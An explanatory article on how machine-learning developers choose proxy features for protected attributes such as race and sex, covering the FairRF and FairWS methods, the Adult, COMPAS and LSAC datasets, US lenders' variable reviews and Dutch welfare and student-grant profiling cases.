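# Choosing proxy features by domain knowledge to reduce bias in machine learning, and what happens when the choice is wrong or incomplete

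## What proxy features are and why bias mitigation relies on them

A proxy feature is an ordinary input to a predictive model that carries information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. For example, a US company might use a model to decide who gets an unsecured personal loan. It wants the model to treat racial groups fairly, but it has no record of applicants' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids a creditor to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages, some small-business loans and self-tests. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for bank examiners, adds that a creditor may not consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction.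 The company does have each applicant's postcode, income, occupation and credit history, and some of these are clues to race.

The company's legal reasons for caring about bias have changed recently. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, US credit law long treated a lending practice as suspect if it had unequal effects without a business justification, even if nobody intended them. The CFPB dropped the doctrine for cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Two civil rights and community groups sued over the change in October, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq advises lenders to keep analyzing outcomes because the same liability survives under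 the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

Other developers also lack data on sensitive attributes. *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy, legal restrictions and the difficulty of collecting the data as the usual reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Where the law allows developers to ask, many people don't answer. The same paper reports that only 14% of teenage users share a complete profile on Meta.

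A lender's model can discriminate by race even without a race column, because other features can predict race. Researchers call leaving the column out fairness through unawareness, or blindness, and few of them defend it. Suppose that past loan officers refused creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones, and that the lender trains its model on those decisions. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match the old decisions as closely as possible. In a segregated city, postcode predicts many of the same refusals as race, so the model gives postcode some of the weight it would have given race and refuses much the same people. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes this as recreating the attribute from the other features, and suggests that a person's taste in music might also serve as a proxy.

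### Three meanings of "proxy"

Writers on fairness use the word "proxy" for three different things, and they do not always make clear which.

In the lending example so far, a proxy is a feature that lets information about race into a model after the developer has removed race itself. Tschantz calls the accuracy with which a feature can recreate the attribute its capacity, and treats it as a matter of degree. A feature can have capacity without a model using it. The statement "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that the two are correlated in the population. It doesn't show that a particular credit model uses zip code in place of race, because that model might ignore zip codes altogether. Tschantz also warns that so many features have a little capacity that an auditor looking for proxies could accuse almost any of them.

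A developer can also use a proxy on purpose, as a stand-in for a missing attribute. To check whether its approvals differ by race, the lender may use the postcode directly, or it may compute an inferred attribute, which is an estimate of each person's race from several proxy features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) notes that US lenders often do this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses surname and place of residence. Wang and colleagues caution that if the stand-in tracks the true attribute poorly, the developer will under- or overestimate the model's bias.

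A proxy can also be a substitute for an outcome. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its records show only reconvictions, and Tschantz observes that some reoffenders escape conviction and some convictions are false. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live farther from work on average, that definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they do the job. Such substitutes can do great harm, but the fault lies in what the model predicts and needs a different remedy. From here on, "proxy" means only a leak or a stand-in.

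The same feature often both helps a model make predictions and reveals a protected attribute. In Sharma's example, length of credit history helps predict repayment but also indicates an applicant's age. Zhao and colleagues used this overlap to make a model fair by sex. They gave the model age, relationship and marital status as inputs and, assuming that data on sex was unavailable, used the same three features in its place during training. The features a developer uses in this way for one protected attribute form the proxy set, which developers usually choose from earlier analyses or expert judgement. Including the wrong feature can therefore weaken a useful predictor and apply the correction to the wrong people.

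### Two gaps between groups

Most experiments in this field report two numbers. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those people whose true outcome is positive. Write S for the protected attribute, with groups a and b, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction:

Demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 given S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = b) |

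Equal opportunity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 given S = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = b, Y = 1) |

Here are invented counts for the lender, where a positive prediction means approval and a positive outcome means that the applicant would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 120 | 40 |
| Approved | 110 | 38 |
| Approved and would repay | 102 | 32 |

The lender approves 110 of 200 people in group A (0.55) and 38 of 100 in group B (0.38), so the demographic parity gap is 0.17. Among those who would repay, it approves 102 of 120 in group A (0.85) and 32 of 40 in group B (0.80), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.05. Most of the demographic parity gap arises because 60% of group A would repay, compared with 40% of group B. To close that gap only by approving more people, the lender would have to accept 17 more from group B, and only 8 of those it turned down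 would repay.

Which gap deserves more weight depends a good deal on whether the second row is reliable. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, recommend the equal opportunity gap where recorded outcomes are reasonably accurate, as in much of healthcare, and the demographic parity gap where they are hard to obtain, as in credit or criminal justice. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Computing either gap requires knowing which column of the table each person belongs in, so a developer who lacks the attribute looks for a proxy.

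Ceccon and colleagues count yes-or-no predictions, as in the table, whereas Zhao and colleagues average the model's predicted probabilities. A model with a gap of 0.10 under one definition may have a different gap under the other, so the two papers' results may not be directly comparable.

### Adult, COMPAS and LSAC

Much of the experimental evidence comes from three public datasets that record the protected attribute, so researchers can hide that column during training and then use it to evaluate the result.

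Each row of the Adult dataset describes one person from a US census survey, with features such as age, occupation and marital status, and a label for whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhao and colleagues count 45,221 rows. The protected attribute is usually sex, and Ceccon and colleagues found that 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants in the United States. Each row is one defendant's record, the label is whether that person reoffended within a set period, and the protected attribute is race. Zhao and colleagues use 11,750 records. In Ceccon and colleagues' version, 61% of white defendants and 48% of African-American defendants have the favourable label, which means no reoffence. The labels are an imperfect measure of reoffending because they depend on whom the police arrest.

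Each row in the LSAC dataset represents one law-school applicant, and the model predicts whether that person passes the bar exam. Zhao and colleagues describe the dataset as 65,307 records from 25 US law schools over the 2005 to 2007 admission cycles, and they use sex as the protected attribute.

Adult draws the most criticism as a benchmark. Its survey answers date from 1994, when $50,000 was a high salary, and no lender or employer makes decisions by predicting whether someone earns more than that. Few women in the data earn above the threshold. Ceccon and colleagues test on a tenth of the roughly 45,000 rows, which includes about 165 women above $50,000. Their logistic regression, which never received sex as an input, had an equal opportunity gap of 0.08 on Adult, equivalent to about thirteen of those women. Leaving out the sex column therefore did not remove the gap, but a difference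 of two or three points between methods on this dataset is weak evidence for preferring one of them.

### How well features reveal the attribute

Proxy strength is how well a feature, or a whole proxy set, predicts the protected attribute. Papers measure it in one of three ways:

- Correlation (Pearson's coefficient) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a feature and the attribute follow a straight line together, with 0 for no linear relation.
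- R-squared is the share of the variation in the attribute that a regression on one or more features accounts for; with a single feature it equals the correlation squared.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier trained to predict the attribute gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

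Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.93 for sex on Adult, but only 0.69 for race on COMPAS. Adult's proxies may well be stronger than those in other datasets, which is another reason to be careful with it.

They also tested how the difference in proxy strength affects a blind model. In Adult's training data, they relabelled a fifth of the women who earned more than $50,000 as earning less, and left the test data unchanged. The equal opportunity gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, and it reached 0.55 when they relabelled all of these women. The model had no sex column, so the false labels could affect its predictions for women in particular only through the other features. Flipping favourable labels for African-American defendants in COMPAS made no statistically significant difference. The gap went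 from 0.17 to 0.21 with a fifth of those labels flipped, and to 0.15 with all of them flipped. With weak proxies, the model could not single out the defendants whose labels were false, and its results for white defendants got worse too.

All three measures average over everyone, so they can miss a strong association confined to a small part of a feature's range. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of all records but 91% of those in one narrow range of a feature. The feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, both close to the values for no association. A flexible model could still use that range to treat some members of the group differently.

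Sharma, following Weerts and colleagues, distinguishes between simple and complex proxies. A simple proxy reveals the attribute by itself. For example, the Adult dataset has a column for a person's relationship to others in the household, and anyone listed as "Husband" is almost certainly a man. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute only together. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of browsing history, where a single website visit may reveal little about a person's gender but the whole pattern of visits can reveal it. A reviewer who checks inputs one at a time can catch the household column but has no obvious way to catch the browsing pattern.

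A developer who has deleted the sensitive attribute could also delete its proxies. Zhao and colleagues tried this and compared the result with the same model trained for accuracy alone on all the features. On Adult, deleting age, relationship and marital status lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.1%. The demographic parity gap narrowed from 0.089 to 0.071, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 0.046 to 0.124. On COMPAS, the proxy set consisted of sex and two columns from the risk tool's own scoring. Deleting it lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 59.5%. The equal opportunity gap narrowed from 0.242 to 0.205, while the demographic parity gap widened slightly. The deleted columns held information about income and reoffending as well as about sex and race. Deleting them also leaves a developer who lacks the sensitive attribute with less information for correcting the model, which is much of the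 reason mitigation methods keep the proxies and use them.

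## How developers draw up the list of proxy features

Someone has to choose the proxy features before a developer can use them to correct a model. The choice is usually based on published findings of disparity, official statistics, earlier analyses of the same data, review by lawyers or other experts, or common sense. Zhao and colleagues draw on several of these sources, and their method takes the list as given, from "domain knowledge or experts". Because their three datasets record the protected attribute, they could also measure how well some of the features track it.

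### The lists for Adult, COMPAS and LSAC

Zhao and colleagues write that they chose every feature from existing analyses or prior domain knowledge, but they give specific reasons only for COMPAS. They cite the news organisation ProPublica, which had reported racial bias in the tool's scores, and US Bureau of Justice Statistics reports as evidence of a correlation between race and sex.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Feature in the proxy set | Specific reason | Correlation with the attribute |
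|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Age | None | 0.05 |
| Adult (sex) | Relationship | None | 0.58 |
| Adult (sex) | Marital status | None | Not reported |
| COMPAS (race) | Score | ProPublica's analysis | 0.27 |
| COMPAS (race) | Decile text | ProPublica's analysis | 0.24 |
| COMPAS (race) | Sex | Bureau of Justice Statistics reports | 0.07 |
| LSAC (sex) | Race | None | Not reported |
| LSAC (sex) | Year | None | Not reported |
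| LSAC (sex) | Residence | None | Not reported |

Common sense is enough to explain the choice of relationship as a proxy for sex, since one of the values in that column is "Husband". It is less help with marital status, because a population has about as many married men as married women. Marital status would be a strong clue to sex only if the sample were lopsided, and a developer without the sex column couldn't check that. Choosing age looks like a mistake, at least by this measure, since its correlation of 0.05 with sex means it accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in sex.

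The LSAC list is the hardest to explain. The year of the admission cycle could indicate an applicant's sex only if the share of women changed noticeably between 2005 and 2007, and it isn't clear why residence would indicate it. Race is itself a protected attribute, so a developer who lacks data on sex may well lack data on race too.

Zhao and colleagues also measured a few features that they had left off their lists. On Adult, type of employer had a correlation of 0.14 with sex, nearly three times that of age. On COMPAS, the duration column had a correlation of 0.30 with race, higher than that of any feature on the list. These correlations are a rough check, because they measure only linear association and take one feature at a time. Age, for example, might predict sex better in combination with other columns. For a categorical column such as relationship, the correlation also depends on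 the number assigned to each category.

Zhao and colleagues' main example of domain knowledge is a study by Vogel and Porter, which found that the black and Hispanic populations of US prisons contain a larger share of young people. They cite it as a reason to expect age to reveal race in criminal records, yet they left age off their list of proxy features for the COMPAS data. Another team that had read the same studies could easily have drawn up a different list.

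### From a reported disparity to a proxy

The COMPAS list depends on the inference that, because ProPublica reported racial bias in the scores, the scores must track race in the data. Zhao and colleagues summarise ProPublica's finding as a tendency for the tool to predict that people of colour would reoffend when they did not. That finding concerns errors about people who did not reoffend, whereas proxy strength concerns everyone in the data. A score could produce more false positives in one group and still predict poorly which group a person belongs to.

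In this case the inference held up moderately well. Zhao and colleagues took their records from ProPublica's repository, so there was no doubt about the population. The score's correlation with race was 0.27, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in race.

Writers often express a disparity as a ratio, which is a poor measure of proxy strength. Suppose past bankruptcy is three times as common in group B as in group A, at 6% against 2%. If a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, 60 from group B and 20 from group A would have a past bankruptcy, so an applicant with one has a 75% chance of being from group B. But the other 1,920 applicants, 96% of the total, include 980 from group A and 940 from group B, so the feature is almost useless for predicting which group they belong to. The correlation between bankruptcy and group membership is 0.10, which means that bankruptcy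 explains about 1% of the variation in group membership.

Official statistics can measure the association between a feature and the sensitive attribute, often in a very large population, but the developer's data may come from a different population. Zhao and colleagues put sex on the COMPAS list because of official reports, but its correlation with race among the COMPAS defendants was only 0.07. How people enter a dataset can also weaken an association. If a lender accepts applications only from people above a minimum income, a national income difference between two groups will probably be smaller among its applicants, or might vanish.

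The COMPAS score raises a further problem because it is the output of the tool that ProPublica criticised. That tool is meant to predict reoffending, as is the new model. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the score correlates slightly more with the label (0.31) than with race (0.27). Its association with race may come partly from faults in the tool and partly from differences in the defendants' recorded histories. A developer can't work out from ProPublica's finding how much comes from each, and so can't know how much useful information a correction would suppress.

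Two of the three features on the list come from COMPAS. A court that had never used the tool would lack both, and would have to build its list from sex and any other features its staff could suggest.

### Earlier analyses of the same data

An earlier analysis of the same data avoids the problem of a mismatched population, provided that it measured how well each feature tracks the attribute. Few developers who need a proxy set have such an analysis, because it requires data on the attribute itself. They can partly get around this by using a similar dataset that includes the attribute. For example, the US ban on asking applicants about race has an exception for mortgages, so a bank could find out which features track race among its mortgage applicants and use the same list for personal loans. The bank would be assuming that the two groups of applicants are alike, which is a smaller version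 of the problem with official statistics.

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) doubt that developers can know the relevant features in advance when there are many features with complicated relationships. They suggest using the data to choose among candidates. For each candidate feature, their procedure fits a mixture model, which sorts people into groups with similar values, and treats those groups as an estimate of the missing attribute. It then builds a corrected model from each estimate and compares the results. For a numeric outcome, it keeps the candidate whose corrected predictions correlate best with the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can keep the candidate whose estimated groups have the most similar average outcomes.

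Neither criterion uses the real attribute. A feature that sorted people at random would do well on the criterion for yes-or-no outcomes, because its groups would have nearly the same average outcome. The screening can discard candidates that make the model perform badly, but the developer still needs an outside reason to think that the resulting groups correspond to race or sex.

### How US lenders review variables

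In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how expert review works in practice. They interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending in the United States: 11 engineers, 10 people from third parties such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. They recruited partly through their professional networks and spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, so the practices they describe may be more thorough than average.

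Ten of the interviewees described procedures for reviewing a model's features one at a time to avoid disparate treatment, which means making lending decisions on the basis of a protected characteristic. This is separate from the disparate impact doctrine that the CFPB dropped after the interviews. Reviewers start with a qualitative check, in which they look for protected characteristics among the features and ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then measure whether any feature correlates highly with a protected characteristic.

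According to a former regulator, institutions often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are not allowed in a model.

Developers should be careful about turning such lists into a proxy set, because a variable can be green for a good business reason, however strongly it correlates with race. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of credit scores, which clearly differ between demographic groups but which reviewers have agreed to accept. A developer who copied only a lender's red list would leave credit scores out of the proxy set.

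Listing proxy features is difficult partly because experts disagree on what makes a variable a proxy. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes several definitions. Under one, proxy discrimination occurs when a variable predicts the outcome because it correlates with a protected attribute. Under another, a variable is objectionable if it still correlates substantially with race after accounting for the applicant's underlying credit risk. A variable could avoid being a proxy under both definitions and still reveal a good deal about race, which is what matters to a developer who wants a stand-in for it. Sharma also points out that the first definition depends on the prediction task, so the same variable might count as a proxy in one model and not in another.

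A lawyer may care more about the alternatives to a variable than about its correlation with the attribute. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a lending model with two apparently neutral variables that are related to marital status. Under disparate impact law, the lender's right to use them depends on whether variables less closely related to marital status would predict equally well. In the example, a statistician replaces them with the applicant's history of military service. If no such replacement existed, the lender could keep the original variables despite their relation to marital status, so legal approval is poor evidence that a feature is not a proxy.

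Missing data also limits the quantitative check. Lenders can estimate race from surname and address, but Black and colleagues found that lenders have no comparable method for most other protected characteristics and often lack data on sex, national origin and disability. For those characteristics, reviewers must rely mostly on the qualitative check. One engineer said that firms mainly tested their credit models for bias by race and sex, and had little interest in working out how to test for the rest because regulators seemed satisfied.

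Black and colleagues report that many firms separate the team that builds a model from the team that checks it for discrimination, and give only the checking team access to demographic data. An engineer described builders who learned that they had to change a model but could not see the analysis behind the decision. The people who know most about how a feature works therefore often can't measure its correlation with race. Black and colleagues don't say who makes the final decision on a variable's colour.

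When the checking team finds a less discriminatory model, the business side decides whether to adopt it, and the fair lending staff advise. Disputes over single variables may well be settled the same way, though the interviews don't establish this.

There is also no agreed correlation at which a variable should move from green to yellow or red. Sharma reports that practitioners like to label features as low, medium or high risk, but that it is unclear how to set cut-offs that suit every demographic group. Several of Black and colleagues' interviewees made a similar complaint about tests of a model's outcomes. One lawyer said that regulators still offered no metrics, and an engineer said that any reasonable method of testing for disparities would do. Practice therefore varies. Another lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data or the usual contents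 of an application form, so it judged variables safe largely because their use was customary.

Lenders can use drop-one analysis to catch a feature that the review missed, and many of the interviewees relied on it. A team removes a single feature, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity between groups shrinks. This can expose a simple proxy but is much less useful for finding a complex one, and several interviewees considered the method outdated for machine learning models.

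### An expert panel on Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) records an independent panel's verdict on 17 of the model's variables. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, convened the panel, whose five members were an ombudsman, a researcher from another ombudsman's office, a city alderman and two academics. They met in June 2023 and gave non-binding advice that the city had not commissioned.

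The panel accepted six variables, including age, missed appointments, participation in a back-to-work programme and household type. It rejected eleven, including postcode, sex, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, and scores for a person's assertiveness and professional appearance.

Only some of these rejections concerned proxies. The panel objected to assertiveness, for example, because nobody can score it objectively. It rejected postcode and low literacy because it considered them proxies for a person's origin, and Rotterdam's court of audit had already warned about low literacy in 2021. The panel's advice contains no measurement of how strongly either variable tracks origin among the city's welfare recipients. Its members relied on general knowledge, as most developers would have to.

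The verdicts also depended on how the city meant to use the model. The panel treated re-examination as a strict and stressful check. It would have been more willing to allow low literacy if the city had used re-examination mainly to help people correct their paperwork, because people who struggle to read are more likely to make mistakes on the forms. Literacy would be just as strongly associated with origin in that case. The panel allowed age even though it is a protected attribute, partly because the city already exempts people over pension age from re-examination. A developer could therefore take postcode and low literacy from the rejected variables as candidate proxies for origin, but should not treat the full list as a proxy set.

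A panel that debates variables one at a time can review only a limited number. Rotterdam's model used 315, according to a press investigation that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. The city's director of income told the reporters that Rotterdam had tried to remove variables related to ethnicity after an external audit, but some had stayed in. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found variables for the languages people speak and for their ability to speak Dutch, and says the ability to speak Dutch is widely considered a proxy for ethnicity. Rotterdam stopped using the model at the start of 2022, according to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, so the question was no longer urgent for the city when the panel met.

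Amsterdam took more care with a similar model and used far fewer features. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 features. None explicitly referred to a protected characteristic, though the designers knew some might act as proxies. When the city tested the first version on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. Biased labels may explain part of this difference, since the city trained the model on the results of past investigations. The city could measure the difference only because it held data on nationality.

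### Common sense and Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from home receive a larger grant. From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to pick out students who might be lying about where they lived. DataGuidance reports that students got a higher risk score if they took a vocational course, were younger or lived closer to their parents. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the profile drew on the experience of DUO's investigators. The Dutch data protection authority later found, according to DataGuidance, that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification.

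The distance criterion is easy to understand, because a claim to have moved out is more doubtful when the person lives very near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) connects all three criteria with indirect discrimination, although none of them looks like a proxy for migration background. Officials visited almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud.

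The first evidence of a problem came from lawyers. Journalists spoke to 32 who had represented accused students, and 97% of their 376 cases involved students with ethnic minority roots, DutchNews.nl reports. The figure covers only students who had found a lawyer, so it doesn't show how the profile treated everyone else. Lacking better data, investigators worked from surnames and estimates until the national statistics office supplied figures on students' migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) quotes the education minister as telling parliament that the bias appeared "even more pronounced than we thought".

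## What mitigation methods do with the chosen features

A developer who has chosen a set of proxy features can delete them, penalise the model when its predictions correlate with them, use them to estimate the missing protected attribute, or alter them so that they reveal less about it. These methods depend on the set in different ways, so a mistake in choosing it can do little harm under one method and serious harm under another.

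### Removing or muting the features

The developer removes a proxy set by deleting the listed columns from the training data and training the model on the rest. Ceccon and colleagues call proxy removal a popular approach and add that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. Some developers instead use projection, which transforms the data to remove the part that correlates with the protected attribute.

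With muting, the developer trains the model on all the features and disables the proxies only when the model makes a prediction, for example by entering the same value for every applicant. ProxyMute, a muting method tested on job recruitment, detects proxies for an attribute such as gender and then disables them. To detect them, it uses an explainability technique, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. The computed list of proxies replaces a hand-made one, though computing it presumably requires data on some people whose gender is known.

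Removal and muting can produce quite different models. Suppose a lender fits a linear model whose score is twice an applicant's income rating plus the rating of the applicant's postcode. Suppose also that the postcode rating rises by half a point on average for each extra point of income. Muting the postcode leaves the weight on income at 2, but deleting the postcode and retraining raises that weight to about 2.5, because income partly predicts the postcode rating. Retraining can therefore restore part of the postcode's influence. Muting avoids this, but a muted model will usually be less accurate than a retrained one, because its remaining weights were fitted with the postcode included.

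A hand-made list of proxies is impractical for free text, because many words in a CV might hint at gender. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses an explainability method to reduce the gender information available to a recruitment tool built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

Removing a feature that was chosen by mistake hurts accuracy because the model loses all the information in it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted race, year and residence from the LSAC data, accuracy in predicting who passes the bar fell from 80.5% to 76.3%. The equal opportunity gap between the sexes narrowed only from 0.042 to 0.037, well within the variation between runs. The deleted features evidently helped predict the exam result, and there is little sign that they carried much bias by sex.

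Omitting a proxy from the list is just as much of a problem, because removal then leaves it in place. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures how much bias can remain. Its auditing tool divides features into protected proxies and "merit" features, and flags decisions that would have gone the other way with the proxies neutralised. The experimenters changed every flagged decision on Adult and measured the result with the disparate impact ratio, which is the less favoured group's rate of positive decisions divided by the more favoured group's. The ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. These are large improvements, but both ratios are still far below 0.80, the usual US threshold. On COMPAS the ratio rose only from 0.645 to 0.703.

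The paper attributes the remaining disparity to features it had labelled as merit, such as education and hours worked, which also correlate with the protected attributes. It calls this a property of the world and the data, not a defect of the audit. That is partly fair, but the result also depends on the choice to count hours worked as merit. Treating hours worked as a proxy would probably have narrowed the disparity further, though it would have meant losing a feature clearly relevant to income.

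### Penalising dependence on the features

Zhao and colleagues designed their own method, FairRF, to avoid that loss. It keeps the proxies as inputs and penalises the model when its predictions rise or fall with them. The developer supplies the training data, the outcome labels and the proxy set, and gets back an ordinary classifier. With K features in the proxy set, training minimises this quantity:

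L + η (λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₖRₖ) + β (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

The weights λ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The other terms are as follows:

- L is the classification loss, which grows as the predictions depart from the recorded outcomes.
- Rⱼ measures how closely the predictions follow proxy j. For each person, multiply the feature's distance from its average by the prediction's distance from its average, then add up the products and drop the sign. The result is the absolute covariance, except that it is a total over people and not an average.
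- η sets the strength of the whole fairness penalty.
- β sets how evenly the method spreads the weights. Without this term, the cheapest solution would be to put all the weight on whichever proxy had the smallest R.

The reasoning behind the penalty is that predictions unrelated to a very close stand-in for race cannot be strongly related to race itself. A model can satisfy the penalty and still use the feature. For example, if income is correlated with postcode, predictions based on income will also be correlated with postcode to some extent, and the model can use the postcode column to cancel out that correlation. A model without the column couldn't do this, which is one advantage of a penalty over deletion.

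Training alternates between the classifier and the weights:

1. Give every proxy the same weight, 1/K, and train the classifier for accuracy alone.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the classifier, by gradient descent, to reduce the classification loss plus the penalty.
3. Hold the classifier fixed, compute each Rⱼ and recalculate the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

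The rule for recalculating the weights has an exact formula:

λⱼ = max(0, (−v − Rⱼ) / (2β))

Here v is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1. In practice −v works as a cut-off. A proxy with an R above the cut-off gets a weight of zero, and a proxy below it gets a weight proportional to its distance from the cut-off. (Zhao and colleagues leave η out of this step, so it doesn't exactly minimise the quantity above, but the effect is the same as choosing a different β.)

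Suppose three proxies have R values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and β is 0.5, so that 2β is 1. If all three had positive weights, the cut-off would have to be about 0.77 for the weights to add up to 1. The third proxy's R value is above that cut-off, so its weight would be negative, and the rule sets it to zero. With only two proxies left, the cut-off is 0.7 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the proxy most closely related to the predictions gets no weight.

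This outcome depends on β. At β = 0.05, the first proxy would get all the weight. At β = 2, the weights would be about 0.42, 0.37 and 0.22, more even but still in the same order. No value of β gives the largest weight to the proxy with the largest R.

The two alternating steps can also reinforce each other. Step 2 tends to lower the R of a proxy with a high weight, and step 3 then tends to raise that weight again. Step 2 does not directly lower the R of a proxy with a weight of zero, so that R may well stay high.

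#### The weights FairRF learned

In a case study of the rule on real data, Zhao and colleagues chose four features from each dataset with a range of correlations with the protected attribute, so these lists differ from their main lists. They tuned η and β to improve fairness without a large loss of accuracy.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Feature | Correlation with the outcome | Correlation with the attribute | Learned weight |
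|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Adult (sex) | Type of employer | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Adult (sex) | Relationship | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Adult (sex) | Education | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS (race) | Sex | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS (race) | Score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS (race) | Decile | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS (race) | Duration | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

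On Adult, relationship is by far the best proxy for sex on the list, but its weight is zero. Zhao and colleagues justify this by noting that relationship is also the best predictor of income among the four, so penalizing it heavily would make the predictions much less accurate. They present the result as evidence that the method can balance accuracy and fairness.

This weighting reduces fairness considerably. Based on the squared correlations, relationship accounts for about a third of the variation in sex. Age and type of employer, which receive all the weight, each account for no more than about 2%. The model can therefore still rely on relationship, which reveals much more about sex than the features being penalized.

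Zhao and colleagues single out duration, on COMPAS, as a case where the method worked well. Duration has the highest correlation with race and almost none with reoffending, and it received more than half the weight. But the weighting formula contains no information about race. Duration received a high weight because the predictions barely tracked it, and it would have received the same weight if it had been unrelated to race. Zhao and colleagues also recommend large weights for proxies that closely track the sensitive attribute. The formula measures only how closely each proxy tracks the predictions, so it gives those proxies large weights only by coincidence.

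They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a small β can concentrate the penalty on features only loosely related to the attribute, while a large β spreads it more evenly but makes accuracy fall faster as η increases. On Adult, the learned weights produced a narrower equal opportunity gap than fixed equal weights did, but a slightly wider demographic parity gap.

Including a feature by mistake can do unexpected damage under this rule. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a fourth feature that has nothing to do with the attribute or the predictions, so that its R is 0. The new weights are about 0.47 for the irrelevant feature, 0.37 and 0.17 for the first two proxies, and still 0 for the third. The irrelevant feature takes the largest share of the penalty because its R is 0. An omitted feature has no penalty, so the model can rely on it more heavily as the penalty discourages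 reliance on the others.

A feature's R also depends on its units. Recording age in months instead of years multiplies its R by twelve, which can push it over the cut-off, so a developer should put the features on a common scale first. R is a total, so it grows with the number of people in each training batch, and a β that works for one batch size may be far too small for a larger one.

### Inferring the attribute and correcting for the estimate

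FairRF treats each proxy as a substitute for the protected attribute. Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, object that this is a strong assumption, because a feature may be noisy or only weakly related to the attribute. Their method, FairWS, combines the proxies into a single inferred attribute and penalises the model when its predictions depend on that attribute.

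#### A generative model

FairWS assumes that each person's data comes from two hidden sets of numbers, a for the protected attribute and z for everything else. The listed proxies and the outcome depend on both a and z, while the unlisted features depend only on z.

The method then proceeds in two stages:

1. A type of neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to estimate a and z from each person's record, and to reconstruct the record from the estimates. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the estimates close to a standard bell curve. An optional extra term discourages a and z from containing the same information.
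2. The developer trains the actual classifier on all the features, proxies included, with a penalty on the covariance between its predictions and the estimated a.

The developer's list matters most where the method assumes that unlisted features depend only on z. If a proxy is missing from the list, the model treats what it reveals about the attribute as part of "everything else", and the penalty doesn't apply to it. Zhu and Wang list age, relationship and marital status for Adult, the same three features Zhao and colleagues used. Their model therefore wrongly treats type of employer as depending only on z, even though it tracks sex better than age does.

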